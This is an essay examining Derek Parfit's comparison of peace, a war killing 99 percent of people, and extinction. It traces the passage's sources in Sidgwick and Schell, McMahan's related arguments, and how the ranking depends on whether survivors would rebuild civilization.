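# Parfit's comparison of peace, 99 percent death and extinction, and its place in the ethics of existential risk

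## The passage and the views it refers to

The three-outcome passage is a short argument about human extinction by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. On the last two pages of the book, 453 and 454, Parfit asks the reader to compare:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war in which 99 percent of the people then alive die;
3. a nuclear war in which everyone dies.

Parfit took it for granted that peace is the best of the three outcomes and extinction the worst, and asked which gap between them is larger. Most people, he supposed, see the larger gap between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people. He thought the gap between that war and one that kills everyone was "very much greater". Below, the *first difference* is how much worse outcome (2) is than (1), and the *second difference* is how much worse outcome (3) is than (2).

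The world had a little under five billion people in 1984. The war in outcome (2) would have killed about 4.7 billion of them, and the war in outcome (3) fewer than 50 million more. If a war's badness depended only on how many people it killed, the difference between peace and outcome (2) would be ninety-nine times the difference between outcomes (2) and (3). Parfit thought the second difference was greater because the last one percent are also the only possible ancestors of everyone who might live later. The passage has since become a standard starting point for writers on existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

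### Section 154

Parfit came to philosophy rather late. He decided to take it up in January 1966, according to Jonathan Dancy's memoir for the British Academy, and the next year he won a place at All Souls College, Oxford, where he wrote the book. Its 154 numbered sections cover self-defeating moral theories, rationality, personal identity and future generations, and the three outcomes appear in the last section. Parfit signed the acknowledgements on 12 September 1983, the day before the text went to the printer, and the book was published in April 1984, according to the London Review of Books.

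Fear of nuclear war was acute in those years. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) wrote that nuclear weapons "threaten to end history". People in the West still argued over whether it would be better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under Soviet rule or to die in a nuclear war. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jefferson McMahan (1986) thought this debate too narrow, mainly because it left out the people who would come afterwards. McMahan had helped Parfit sort his papers and check his references for *Reasons and Persons*, and Parfit commented on McMahan's essay.

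Section 154, "How both Human History, and the History of Ethics, May Be Just Beginning", opens with ethics rather than war. Parfit first argues against the belief that moral philosophy cannot progress because everything has already been said. He replies that few people had ever made non-religious ethics their life's work: perhaps Buddha and Confucius, a few Greeks and Romans, David Hume in part, and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. The atheists who taught moral philosophy after Sidgwick mostly did meta-ethics. They wrote about what moral words mean and whether moral claims can be objective, and left aside which outcomes are good and which acts are wrong. By Parfit's reckoning, many people had worked systematically on those last questions only since about 1960, which made non-religious ethics the youngest and least advanced of the sciences.

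Parfit then presents the three outcomes without a transition. He cites no survey for what "most people believe" about them. An essay in The New York Review of Books says he "guessed", which is fair, since psychologists did not put the question to the public until decades later.

Parfit says that two very different groups of people share his ranking, and that both would appeal to the same fact. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. What has happened so far may therefore be a tiny fraction of civilized history. If that whole possible history were a day, he writes, the part so far would fill only a fraction of a second.

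Parfit's arithmetic is right. If a billion years are scaled down to a day of 86,400 seconds, five thousand years take up 0.43 seconds and ten thousand take up 0.86. The past is therefore a fraction of a second whether civilization began with the first writing or with early farming. Even if the future lasted only a million years, the same past would take up only about seven to fourteen minutes of the day.

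Parfit's inference from this fact to his ranking is less secure than the arithmetic. He writes that the difference between (2) and (3) "may thus be" the difference between the tiny fraction and all the rest. This holds only if the survivors of outcome (2) rebuild something like the civilization they lost, and he does not mention recovery. If they never rebuilt, the smaller war would already have destroyed most of what the larger one would.

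The first of his two groups is the Classical Utilitarians, who hold that we should produce the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. Like Sidgwick, they would consider the destruction of mankind by far the worst conceivable crime, and they would say it was bad because of the happiness it prevented.

The other group cares little about the total amount of happiness and values what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": science, art, and moral progress towards a just world-wide community. Extinction would prevent further achievements in all of these. Parfit explains that this would be so bad because, on this view, the highest achievements matter most and are still to come. Someone who valued the ideal goods but thought that the best music and mathematics had already been produced could not use the argument in this form.

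Parfit then returns to his opening subject, non-religious ethics. He thinks it is the least advanced of the arts and sciences, and so the one in which progress could be greatest. In his view, belief in God or in many gods had prevented the free development of moral reasoning, and open disbelief by a majority was very recent. Nobody could yet tell whether people would come to agree in ethics as they do in mathematics. He ends the book with the remark that "it is not irrational to have high hopes". The comparison of the three outcomes is therefore part of an argument for optimism about moral philosophy, though readers who know it only as a quotation may take it for a warning about war.

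Retellings also tend to keep one of the two reasons and drop the other. The New York Review essay explains the ranking by a vast reduction in possible happiness. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen says that people who agree that extinction would be especially bad agree much less about why, and he cites Parfit's book for the answer that appeals to the number of flourishing lives. Section 154 does contain that answer, but it gives more space to the ideal goods.

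### Two wordings

The passage circulates in two versions. In the first printing, Parfit wrote of destroying mankind "as we now could" and said that this outcome "would be much worse" than most people think. The 1987 reprint has "as we now can" and "will be much worse", and later quotations usually use this wording. Parfit also revised the surrounding sentences for the reprint. He changed the ranking from one that "is the view of" two groups to one "held by" them, and wrote that Classical Utilitarians "hold" it rather than "would accept" it. He also changed "since about 1960" to "since the 1960s", and called disbelief in God "a recent event" rather than "a very recent event".

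Oxford University Press issued a corrected paperback in 1986 and a further corrected reprint in 1987, so the change was made in one of those two years. Parfit added a note to the introduction for each round of corrections. Neither note lists page 453, but 1987 is more likely because only that year's note mentions stylistic revisions. The three outcomes and the sentence that ranks the two differences are the same in both versions.

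### A ranking of outcomes

The words "could" and "can" describe what people have the power to do, not how likely extinction is, and Parfit gives no probability anywhere in the section. Two years later, McMahan reported that most scientists seemed to think a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. This does not affect the ranking, which compares how bad the outcomes would be if they happened.

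The ranking also makes no claim about duty. Earlier in the book, Parfit explains that when he calls one outcome better than another, he does not mean that anyone has acted better. In his sense, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not occurred, though nobody was to blame for it. The passage's only judgment of conduct is the word "crime", which Parfit attributes to the utilitarians.

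How much has to be added before the ranking yields a policy is plain from McMahan's essay, which argues for one. He holds that nuclear war would be a greater evil than Soviet domination, chiefly because it could deprive the world of future generations. To get from there to a conclusion about weapons he needs several further premises:

- nuclear deterrence, as the superpowers practised it, carried a significant probability of war, even within about 30 years;
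- if the United States gave up its nuclear weapons, the chance of Soviet domination would not rise by significantly more than the chance of nuclear war fell;
- no other bad effect of disarming, such as a greater risk of conventional war, would outweigh the gain;
- it is right to accept a higher chance of a bad outcome in return for a similar cut in the chance of a much worse one.

McMahan can conclude that unilateral nuclear disarmament would be better than deterrence as it stood only if all these premises hold. Each can be disputed, and the philosopher Gregory Kavka disputed the last. Kavka argued that where we have no reliable numbers, we should choose the policy that gives the best chance of avoiding disaster altogether. He thought this favoured deterrence, even though deterrence was more likely than disarmament to end in nuclear war, which both he and McMahan considered worse than Soviet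 rule. McMahan replied that nobody could be sure which policy had the lower overall chance of disaster, so it was unclear whether Kavka's principle applied.

Parfit does more than rank the three outcomes, however. He also claims that one difference between them is greater than another, which requires some way of comparing *how much* worse things get at each step. He did not believe that such comparisons could be exact. He wrote that there is "only rough or partial comparability" between populations with different numbers of people and different qualities of life. Rough comparability may be enough here, since he claims that one difference is far greater than the other.

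### Four ideas from population ethics

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Comparing peace with extinction is an extreme case. Part Four of *Reasons and Persons* did much to establish the subject's terms, which the rest of the argument about the three outcomes uses.

On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being, whoever has it. Ten billion people whose lives are each worth 10 units have a total of 100 billion units, while twenty billion people whose lives are each worth 6 units have a total of 120 billion. The existence of the larger population would therefore be better, although everyone in it is worse off. Parfit compares this to two bottles that are each more than half full, which together hold more than one full bottle. The total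 view is the part of Classical Utilitarianism that ranks outcomes.

On the *average view*, the better outcome is the one with the higher well-being per life, so the outcome with ten billion people is better, at 10 per life against 6. Parfit insists that the average must include everyone who ever lives. If it included only the people alive after we have acted, we could improve the world by killing all but the most ecstatic people. Apart from the harm to those who die, extinction makes things worse on the average view only if later people would have had better lives than the average so far.

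On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Jan Narveson defended a view of this kind, which holds that it is good to make people happy but morally neutral to create happy people. On such a view, people whom extinction would prevent from being born lose nothing, so the difference between 99 percent death and extinction seems to shrink to the loss suffered by the last one percent. Parfit rejected such views because of what he called the Non-Identity Problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when children are conceived, and after three centuries everyone in a community may owe their existence to the policy chosen. A reckless energy policy could then kill thousands of people in the distant future and yet be worse for none of them, since without it they would never have lived. Parfit still thought such a policy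 was plainly bad. In a late paper, he called principles that imply ending human history need not be worse "deeply mistaken", though he granted that this was not obvious, since it is natural to wonder how an outcome can be bad if it is bad for nobody.

The total view implies the *Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with an excellent quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. In the figures used above, more than a trillion lives worth a tenth of a unit each would have a greater total value than the ten billion excellent ones. Parfit chose the name because he found the conclusion very hard to accept, and he considered it a strong reason to resist the total view. He thought this objection held even though nobody could ever face such a choice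 in practice, because we can easily imagine a life barely worth living and can imagine there being very many of them.

### The missing theory

Parfit wanted a theory of beneficence, an account of our reasons to make outcomes better, which he called Theory X. It had to solve the Non-Identity Problem and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It also had to avoid what he called the Absurd Conclusion, which threatens views that limit how much good extra happiness can do in any one period but set no such limit on how bad suffering can be. And it had to solve the Mere Addition Paradox, in which steps that each look harmless, starting with adding people whose lives are worth living, lead back towards the Repugnant Conclusion.

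He did not find it. On page 451 he says so: "I failed to find the principle to which we should appeal". He calls the result disturbing, and goes so far as to suggest keeping it from the people who decide about nuclear energy, who would be likelier to choose rightly if they went on believing, falsely, that a risky policy would be against the interests of those it later killed. (The 1987 text drops the name Theory X from this page and speaks of "the principle we need". The admission stays.)

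Two pages later he ranks the three outcomes without any sign of doubt.

This is odd, and not only in tone. Parfit himself had connected the missing theory to nuclear weapons. At the start of his chapter on the Repugnant Conclusion, he calls it an "awesome question" how many people there should ever be, and adds that our answer may affect our view about nuclear weapons. He also cannot simply adopt the utilitarians' reason, because he has just spent several chapters resisting the principle behind it. He never says which of the two groups, if either, he belongs to.

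Parfit had argued that both the average view and the person-affecting view should be rejected, and he predicted that Theory X, whatever it turned out to be, would not take a person-affecting form. This removes the views most obviously opposed to his ranking. He could also point to two groups who disagree about nearly everything else that matters but agree that the second difference is greater. Their agreement does not prove that every other view would support the ranking, and Parfit did not try to show that each remaining theory would treat the loss of the last one percent as so much worse than the loss of the other ninety-nine.

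## What Parfit took from Sidgwick and from Schell

Henry Sidgwick is the only philosopher Parfit names when comparing the three outcomes. Parfit credits him with the judgment that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes, and with the phrase "ideal goods", but gives no page for either. Both go back to Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1907), the posthumous seventh edition of a treatise first published in 1874. In both passages, Sidgwick was making a different point from Parfit's. Parfit may also owe something to Schell, whose book on nuclear war he lists in his bibliography but never discusses.

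### A universal refusal to have children

Sidgwick's remark about the greatest crime concerns celibacy. In Book IV, chapter V, he asks when a utilitarian may break a rule that does good when people generally follow it. Some exceptions are just more complicated rules. For example, if it is right for one person to lie about how he voted in a secret ballot, it is right for anyone in that position. The harder case is a person who thinks his act will produce the most happiness but would not want everyone to act as he does.

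Kant's principle that one must be able to will one's maxim as a universal law seems to forbid such acts. Sidgwick thinks it need not, because the maxim can include the belief that few others will do the same. He points out that an army may break a bridge by marching over it, but nobody would say that a single traveller tends to destroy it.

Sidgwick's main example is celibacy. "A universal refusal to propagate the human species would be the greatest of conceivable ...", he writes, as a step in his defence of people who do not have children. He makes clear that he is speaking from the utilitarian point of view, and on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. If Kant's test took no account of what other people will do, anyone who stayed single for the sake of his own happiness would be a criminal. Common sense allows people to stay single because there is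 no danger of the population running short. In Sidgwick's day, people thought the tendency to have children too strong, if anything.

Sidgwick does not extend his defence of people who choose not to marry to people who lie. Most people would still want to marry even if everyone agreed that nobody has to, but honesty would not survive a general agreement that anyone may lie as long as most people tell the truth.

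Parfit replaces Sidgwick's universal refusal to have children with the destruction of mankind. In a universal refusal nobody dies early, so on the utilitarian view the crime consists almost entirely in the loss of the happiness that later people would have had. A war that killed everyone would forfeit the same future and also cut short every life then being lived, often painfully, so utilitarians must count it as worse. Taken literally, then, Sidgwick's claim that the refusal would be the greatest conceivable crime is wrong. Parfit's version is a fair inference from Sidgwick's, and easier to defend. But when Parfit writes that utilitarians would say this "as Sidgwick did", he gives the impression that Sidgwick was considering a violent end of mankind, which he was not doing in this passage.

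The condition about animals also matters less in a war. Sidgwick counts the pleasure of every sentient being, so if people stopped having children, he would have to weigh the happiness of the animals that lived on after humanity against the human happiness lost. But a nuclear war large enough to kill every human would also kill many animals.

Even the word "crime" fits the war better than it fits a universal refusal to have children. A few people would start the war and everyone would suffer from it, whereas everyone would take part in the refusal. By Sidgwick's own argument, each person who refused could be blameless, so long as each had good reason to expect that others would have children.

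Sidgwick's celibacy case does share one feature with Parfit's comparison, though it involves no killing. If 99 percent of people had no children, the remaining one percent could in time restore the population, which would be impossible if nobody had any. Sidgwick does not work through these numbers.

### Why numbers count

Sidgwick explains why he thinks the refusal so bad in Book IV, chapter I, where he says a utilitarian should count the happiness of every sentient being, whenever it lives. He argues that the time at which a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". The interests of posterity therefore matter as much as those of the living, except insofar as our effects on later people, and even their existence, are less certain.

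On pages 415 and 416, Sidgwick takes up a question that he says many utilitarians had overlooked. Since we can influence how many people there will be, should we aim for the highest average happiness or the greatest total? He thinks it clear that if more people can live without lowering the average, there should be as many as possible. If extra people would lower the average, he thinks we should weigh the happiness they gain against the happiness everyone else loses.

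Sidgwick thinks a population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. Suppose that a country has 10 million people with an average happiness of 10 units, and that adding 5 million would lower the average to 8. The original inhabitants would lose 20 million units and the newcomers would have 40 million, so the total would rise from 100 million to 120 million, and Sidgwick would prefer the larger population. By the same reasoning, a one percent increase in population is worthwhile if average happiness falls by less than about one percent. Sidgwick says that economists of Malthus's school, by contrast, often assumed that growth should stop where the average was highest. He admits that the exactness of his rule looks absurd when people can only make rough guesses in practice, but he thinks a rough calculation goes better if one knows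 what the exact one would be.

This is the total view, which Parfit himself resisted, and it gives the utilitarians in his passage their reason.

Parfit's ranking inherits two of Sidgwick's assumptions. Sidgwick gives happiness no less weight for coming later, so a utilitarian can count the whole billion years that Parfit mentions. But Sidgwick qualifies this with a proviso about uncertainty, which Parfit respects only by writing that past civilization "may" be a tiny fraction of the whole.

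The other assumption is that human life contains more pleasure than pain on average. Sidgwick knew that "thoughtful persons" had denied this. He replied that most people, in most conditions, act as if death were one of the worst evils for themselves and those they love, and that criminal justice rests on the same view. That is decent evidence about people who are already alive, though the fear of death might also be an instinct that reveals little about whether a life is happy. It is much weaker evidence about people who might live thousands of centuries from now, or in the ruins after a war. If the average were below zero, the same multiplication would make a universal refusal to have children the best thing people could do.

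### Ideal goods

The phrase "ideal goods" is Sidgwick's, but he rejects the view it belongs to. In Book III, chapter XIV, he asks what is ultimately good and considers the suggestion that it includes more than pleasant feeling. He describes one man who would rather know the truth, even if it is more painful, than live with comfortable fictions, and another who prefers freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude. Such people, he says, want a certain relation between their minds and something outside them. The first man would think his choice mistaken if the supposed truth turned out to be false, which would make no sense if he had wanted only the experience of believing it. If relations of this kind are good in themselves, then benevolence should aim at happiness and also at "ideal goods", which he lists as virtue, truth, beauty and freedom.

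In the next section Sidgwick rejects the suggestion. He says that once we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he borrows from Bishop Butler, we can justify the importance we attach to these things only by what they do for the happiness of sentient beings. He adds that common sense praises them roughly in proportion to the pleasure they yield. People admire knowledge most when it has proved fruitful, and when somebody seriously challenges a branch of science, as had recently happened with vivisection, both sides argue about its usefulness. He thinks people can take even virtue too far, if they cultivate it to the point of fanaticism and neglect everything else that makes life happy. He does think it sensible to pursue truth or beauty for its own sake, but he justifies this by happiness too, since people who care about such things tend to be happier than people who aim only at happiness.

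Sidgwick had used the phrase in the same spirit earlier, in Book I, where he says that it is reasonable to seek "beauty, knowledge, and other ideal goods" only so far as they contribute to happiness or to the perfection of human life. So he supplied the names for both of Parfit's groups but belonged to only one of them. Parfit does not say that Sidgwick held both views, but he also does not warn readers who might assume it.

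Parfit also changed the list. His sciences correspond to Sidgwick's truth and his arts to Sidgwick's beauty, but moral progress towards a just world-wide community has no exact counterpart. Sidgwick's closest equivalents are virtue and "some ideal constitution of society", which he mentions as a possible alternative to truth and beauty. Sidgwick would not have valued Parfit's just community for its own sake, since he calls it paradoxical to think that people would still want any form of social order if they were certain it did nothing for the general happiness.

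The more important change is from relations to achievements. Someone who contemplates a beautiful object today has the whole of that good today, and the good can recur in every generation without getting any greater. Parfit's goods build up over time, which is why he can place the best of them in future centuries. Sidgwick briefly mentions a similar idea in the Book I passage, where he observes that a person may care more about the development of knowledge than about any particular mind's having it, and may treat that development as an ultimate end.

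Sidgwick's last objection still bears on Parfit's second group, the lovers of art and science. Anyone who values ideal goods as well as happiness needs a common standard for comparing these goods with one another and with happiness, and Sidgwick writes that he had failed to find one. Parfit's second group needs such a standard because, to rank the second difference above the first, they must hold that the achievements lost through extinction outweigh the deaths of some 4.7 billion people. Even if they see little value in the mere sum of happiness, they still have to decide how much weight those deaths should have.

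### Schell's two losses

Schell published *The Fate of the Earth* in 1982, two years before Parfit's book. Brian Martin writes in *The fate of extinction arguments* that it was the first careful argument that a nuclear war had a significant chance of causing human extinction, although many people had believed this for decades. Schell's middle chapter is about what extinction would mean.

Schell writes on page 115 that if a war killed everyone, the untimely deaths would be an unimaginably huge loss, and the cancellation of all future generations would be a "separate, distinct loss" that was "in a sense even huger". He separates the two losses by imagining two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills most people, but a few million survive on a habitable Earth and perhaps one day restore the population to its former size. In the other, somebody releases a substance that sterilizes everyone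 and does no other harm. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day", but the world would slowly empty of people.

Parfit's outcomes, Schell's catastrophes and Sidgwick's universal refusal then fall into four cases:

| Outcome | Are most or all living people killed? | Are future generations lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | No | No |
| A war that a small minority survives | Yes | No, if the survivors repopulate the Earth |
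| Universal childlessness, by choice or by sterilization | No | Yes |
| A war that kills everyone | Yes | Yes |

Parfit uses every row except the third. In his comparison, the future is lost because the last one percent also die, so the second difference, between 99 percent death and extinction, always includes some killing. Schell's example of a sterilizing substance involves the loss of the future without any killing. Parfit later used his own example of a childless world. Schell also says explicitly that the survivors of mass death might repopulate the Earth, which Parfit leaves the reader to assume.

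Parfit's argument closely resembles Schell's. Both compare a war that leaves a few survivors with human extinction, and both think the lost future is a greater loss than the lost lives, though only Schell qualifies this with "in a sense". Parfit adds a comparison of three outcomes in order, peace, 99 percent death and extinction, and asks which of the two differences between them is greater.

### The second death

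Schell's reasons for his view are quite unlike a utilitarian's. He draws on Genesis, in which God punishes Adam and Eve for eating from the tree of knowledge by making them mortal. Schell argues that mankind has now eaten more of the fruit, in the form of nuclear physics, and faces a "second death", that of the species. "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth", he writes. He takes from Hannah Arendt the idea of a common world, the institutions, cities, works of art and bodies of knowledge that people find when they are born and leave behind when they die. An individual's death does not harm that world, but extinction would end it.

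Schell denies that anyone can estimate how much value is at stake, which a utilitarian would try to do next. He argues that we judge tools by their usefulness, laws by their justice and paintings by their beauty, but that all these standards assume there are people to whom such things matter. Mankind is therefore the measurer, "and is himself measureless". Schell even denies that we can say in any simple sense that the end of the world would be bad.

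Schell still argues from risk. He writes that the chance of extinction may be a fraction, but the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite", and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concludes that we must act as if we knew for certain that using nuclear weapons would end our species.

This argument proves too much. If any chance of an infinite loss is as bad as a certainty, a treaty that cut the risk of extinction from ten percent to one percent would achieve nothing, because the expected loss would be infinite before and after. Parfit's version avoids this problem because a billion years is finite, and so is the happiness it could contain.

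Schell also disagrees with utilitarians about what may be done to prevent extinction. A utilitarian who thinks that extinction would be by far the worst of crimes will find it hard to rule out any lesser crime that would prevent it. Schell says that nothing would justify committing such crimes. He feared that governments, which already excused abuses in the name of national security, would excuse far more in the name of human survival. He thought that the United States and the Soviet Union had begun to do this during the détente of the 1970s.

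Schell also saw how hard it is to say who loses from extinction. The living would be dead and the unborn would never exist to regret it, so extinction "doesn't seem to happen to anybody". He asks what crime it is to cancel a multitude of people whom nobody has yet conceived, and against whom one would commit it. Sidgwick had already given a utilitarian answer to the question of what unborn people mean to us, with celibacy in mind, though Schell believed that no one had thought to ask it before the nuclear age.

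### Whether Parfit used Schell

Parfit lists Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* in the bibliography of *Reasons and Persons*, on page 538. The index of names gives no other page for Schell, so Parfit does not seem to have cited him in the text or notes.

Parfit says in his acknowledgements that, because of a weak memory and a failure to make proper notes, he is certain he has presented as his own many claims that he should have attributed to others. He hopes that most of these forgotten sources are at least in the bibliography. Schell, who is listed there, could be one of them. But Jefferson and Sally McMahan helped compile the bibliography, and Jefferson McMahan may have supplied the entry. He had reviewed Schell's book in July 1982 for the London Review of Books, which described him as a research student at Cambridge.

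In that review, *The End of the Future*, McMahan (1982) set out Schell's two losses and reported that Schell considered the loss of future generations "supreme". The following spring he wrote the essay on nuclear deterrence that Parfit commented on and listed as forthcoming in his own bibliography. The essay cites Schell several times, so Parfit had probably at least heard of Schell's argument by the time he signed his acknowledgements in September 1983. It is less clear whether he got the three outcomes from it. He had already published work on future generations, and he could have thought of a war with survivors on his own, as a way to separate the deaths from the lost future.

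Another resemblance between Parfit and Schell is probably weaker evidence of influence. Schell quotes Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership in all science, in all art and in every virtue, which needs many generations to reach its ends. Parfit's ideal goods are science, art and moral progress, in the same order. But Sidgwick also speaks of people who value "knowledge, art, etc." and virtue apart from the pleasure they bring, and Parfit credits him rather than Schell.

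### Two planets

McMahan admired Schell's book but thought it did not justify its main conviction. Schell had said that future people would be glad to have been born, and that we should want them to be born for their own sakes. McMahan replied by imagining that we could settle a second planet as well as the Earth, doubling the number of people who ever live. Declining to settle it would deny life to about as many people as letting mankind die out on its only planet. If what matters is how many good lives there are, the two choices are equally bad, which hardly anybody believes.

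This is also an objection to the utilitarians in Parfit's passage. They would have to accept that the two are equally bad, other things being equal, because for them it makes no difference whether the same lives are spread over many centuries or several planets.

By the spring of 1983 McMahan thought he could answer it. In the essay on deterrence, McMahan gives three reasons for making sure that there are future generations:

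- people alive now would lose much of the meaning of their lives if they expected to be the last generation, because they rely on later people to carry on their projects and remember their works;
- the continued development of our culture may be valuable in itself, whatever its effect on the living;
- there is a moral reason to give people the benefit of a life worth living.

Leaving the second planet empty would go against only the last of these, which explains why extinction seems so much worse. McMahan withdrew his criticism of Schell in a note, calling it unjust because the ideas behind his own solution were already implicit in Schell's book. But in another note in the same essay, he called the crucial assumptions in Schell's explanation controversial and undefended.

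McMahan's defence of the last reason starts from the judgment, which few would dispute, that it is wrong to create someone whose life will be so miserable that it is worse than no life. He thinks the best explanation is that this harms the person created. If being given a bad life can harm someone, being given a good one must benefit them, and most people accept that we have some reason to benefit others. So we have some reason to create people who will be happy.

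The most promising solution is that an act can be wrong only if it is bad or worse for somebody. The miserable child would then have a complaint, but the happy child who never exists would not. McMahan rejects this view because of the Non-Identity Problem, in which a policy is plainly bad though worse for nobody. He takes his example from Parfit, and the two were clearly exchanging arguments on this subject while Parfit was finishing his book.

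McMahan also anticipates the Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid it, he suggests that quality and numbers are separate values, and that once the quality of life falls to a certain level, no increase in the number of lives can make up for a further fall. He calls this the crudest of sketches. But unlike Parfit, he offers some principle that would let someone reject the total view and still count the lives that extinction would prevent.

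### Sagan's estimate

McMahan's essay was not published until 1986. In its last note, McMahan reports that scientists had come to think extinction much more probable because of the theory of nuclear winter, which predicted that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the Earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory, quantified the loss from extinction in *Nuclear War and Climate Catastrophe* (1983), an article in Foreign Affairs.

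Sagan assumed that the population would stay at about its present size, that people would live about a hundred years, and that mankind would last ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Five billion people per century for 100,000 centuries comes to 500 trillion people. By that measure, he wrote, extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. He also mentioned other measures, including the loss of culture and science.

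The article came out in the winter, after Parfit's text had gone to the printer, so it cannot have been one of his forgotten sources. It gives the figure Parfit left out, Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people. That is about 100,000 times the 4.7 billion who would die in outcome (2), and the ratio rises to about ten million to one if we use Parfit's billion years instead of Sagan's ten million. Both ratios assume that the survivors of outcome (2) would eventually rebuild the population to its old size.

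## When the second difference is the larger one

Parfit's ranking depends on whether the survivors of the smaller war recover, and we can work out how much using three quantities. Let *W* be the value of the remaining lives of everyone now alive, and *F* the value of all later history if there is peace. Let *q* be the share of *F* that we should expect to remain after a war that kills 99 percent of people. It would be 1 if the survivors were certain to rebuild everything at once, and close to 0 if they soon died out.

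Suppose that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, as the total view has it. Peace is then worth W + F, the 99 percent war leaves 0.01W + qF, and extinction leaves nothing. Subtraction gives the two differences:

- the first difference, between peace and 99 percent death, is 0.99W + (1 − q)F;
- the second difference, between 99 percent death and extinction, is 0.01W + qF.

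The second difference is larger only if (2q − 1)F is greater than 0.98W. If W and F are both positive, this requires q to be more than one half, however long the future is.

Parfit claimed more than this, since he called the second difference "very much greater". When F is vast, W hardly matters, and the ratio of the second difference to the first approaches q/(1 − q). This ratio is only 1.5 when q is 0.6, but it is 9 when q is 0.9 and 99 when q is 0.99.

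### A long future and a short one

If five billion people are alive at any time during Parfit's billion years, and each lives 70 years instead of the hundred that Sagan assumed, about 71 quadrillion people would live in that time, or 14 million times the population of 1984. If we count each person alive now as having a whole life ahead, which overstates the years they have left, F is about 14 million times W. The exact length of the habitable period makes little difference. The end notes to William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* cite estimates of roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion years and use a cautious 500 million, which would still make F about 7 million times W. Nick Bostrom's later population figures, which include the settlement of space, are far larger.

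With an F this large and a q of 0.99, the 99 percent war destroys one percent of the expected future, a loss of about 143,000W, while the deaths themselves are a loss of 0.99W. Anyone who adds up value in this way must say that the small chance of never recovering is over 140,000 times as bad as the deaths of nearly five billion people. Parfit does not mention this consequence.

Now suppose that humanity always faces an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. It would then last about 1,000 years on average, and F would be only about 14 times W. If recovery is certain, the second difference is still about 14 times the first. The table gives the ratio of the second difference to the first for both futures.

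| Share of the future that remains after the 99 percent war (q) | Billion-year future (F = 14 million W) | Thousand-year future (F = 14W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 12 |
| 1 | 14 million | 14 |

Cutting the future by a factor of a million has little effect on the ratio unless recovery is nearly certain. At a q of 0.9, the ratio falls from 9 to about 5. But lowering q from 0.9 to 0.5 reverses the ranking in both columns.

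A delay in rebuilding also lowers q. In a billion-year future, losing even 30,000 years makes a trivial difference. In the thousand-year future, the effect depends on where the danger comes from. If everyone, including small bands of survivors, faces the risk of 0.1 percent a year, the survivors have only a 37 percent chance of lasting the thousand years they might need to rebuild. In that case q is well below one half and the first difference is larger. But if the danger comes from advanced weapons, the survivors would not face it until they had rebuilt, and the delay would lower q only slightly.

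### The evidence on recovery

The philosopher David Thorstad retold the comparison in a blog post, *High Risk, Low Reward*, and added the premise Parfit had left out, that civilization "could, and likely would, be rebuilt" after the smaller war. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, introduced an interview about collapse by saying that anyone who accepts Parfit's argument should find the likelihood of recovery very important in practice. That is true, but the argument itself already depends on how likely recovery is.

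Luisa Rodriguez, the guest in that interview, asked in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She relied on popular books, interviews with experts and rough calculations, and called the result a first step.

Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people, so Parfit's war falls between the last two. She judged extinction very unlikely if 90 percent died and fairly unlikely if 99.99 percent died, even with wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter. A 99.99 percent loss would leave 800,000 people. Leftover food and tools would give them time to learn to farm and fish, and she thought a population might need only 100 to 1,000 people to remain viable. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not between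 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

She also offered a toy calculation in which eight million survivors are divided into 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is only about 1 in 3,000. A war that killed 99 percent of people today would leave about 80 million, enough for 800 groups of 100,000, so the odds would be the same with groups ten times as large.

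The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others'. Rodriguez says that if this is wrong, the calculation underestimates the chance of extinction. She expects a catastrophe to spare some regions, and thinks that parts of the Southern Hemisphere might still be able to grow food in a nuclear winter. But a war that kills 99 percent of people cannot have spared many regions. One study in MacAskill's notes estimates that an all-out war between Russia and NATO would kill 51 million people, and others estimate that a Russian attack on the United States would kill tens to hundreds of millions. To kill 99 percent of the world's people, the war would have to do much more damage to the climate, farming or health, and that damage would also make it harder for the survivors to stay alive. So q should be lower for this war than for a disaster that killed people at random and left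 everything else unchanged.

Survival also does not guarantee recovery. In a companion piece drafted in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez supposes that the survivors lose both industry and farming and must live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return wherever the climate allows it, since it began independently in several places after the last ice age. The industrial revolution happened only once, so historians are unsure how much it depended on luck. Some think Rome or Song China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

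Rodriguez's best guess is that the right conditions for industry arise about once in 10,000 years. If Britain had only a one-in-ten chance of its early success, she puts the expected wait at about 90,000 years. But survivors would have books, scrap metal and machines to take apart, which she thinks would let them progress roughly 3 to 90 times faster. She therefore estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic assumption about Britain.

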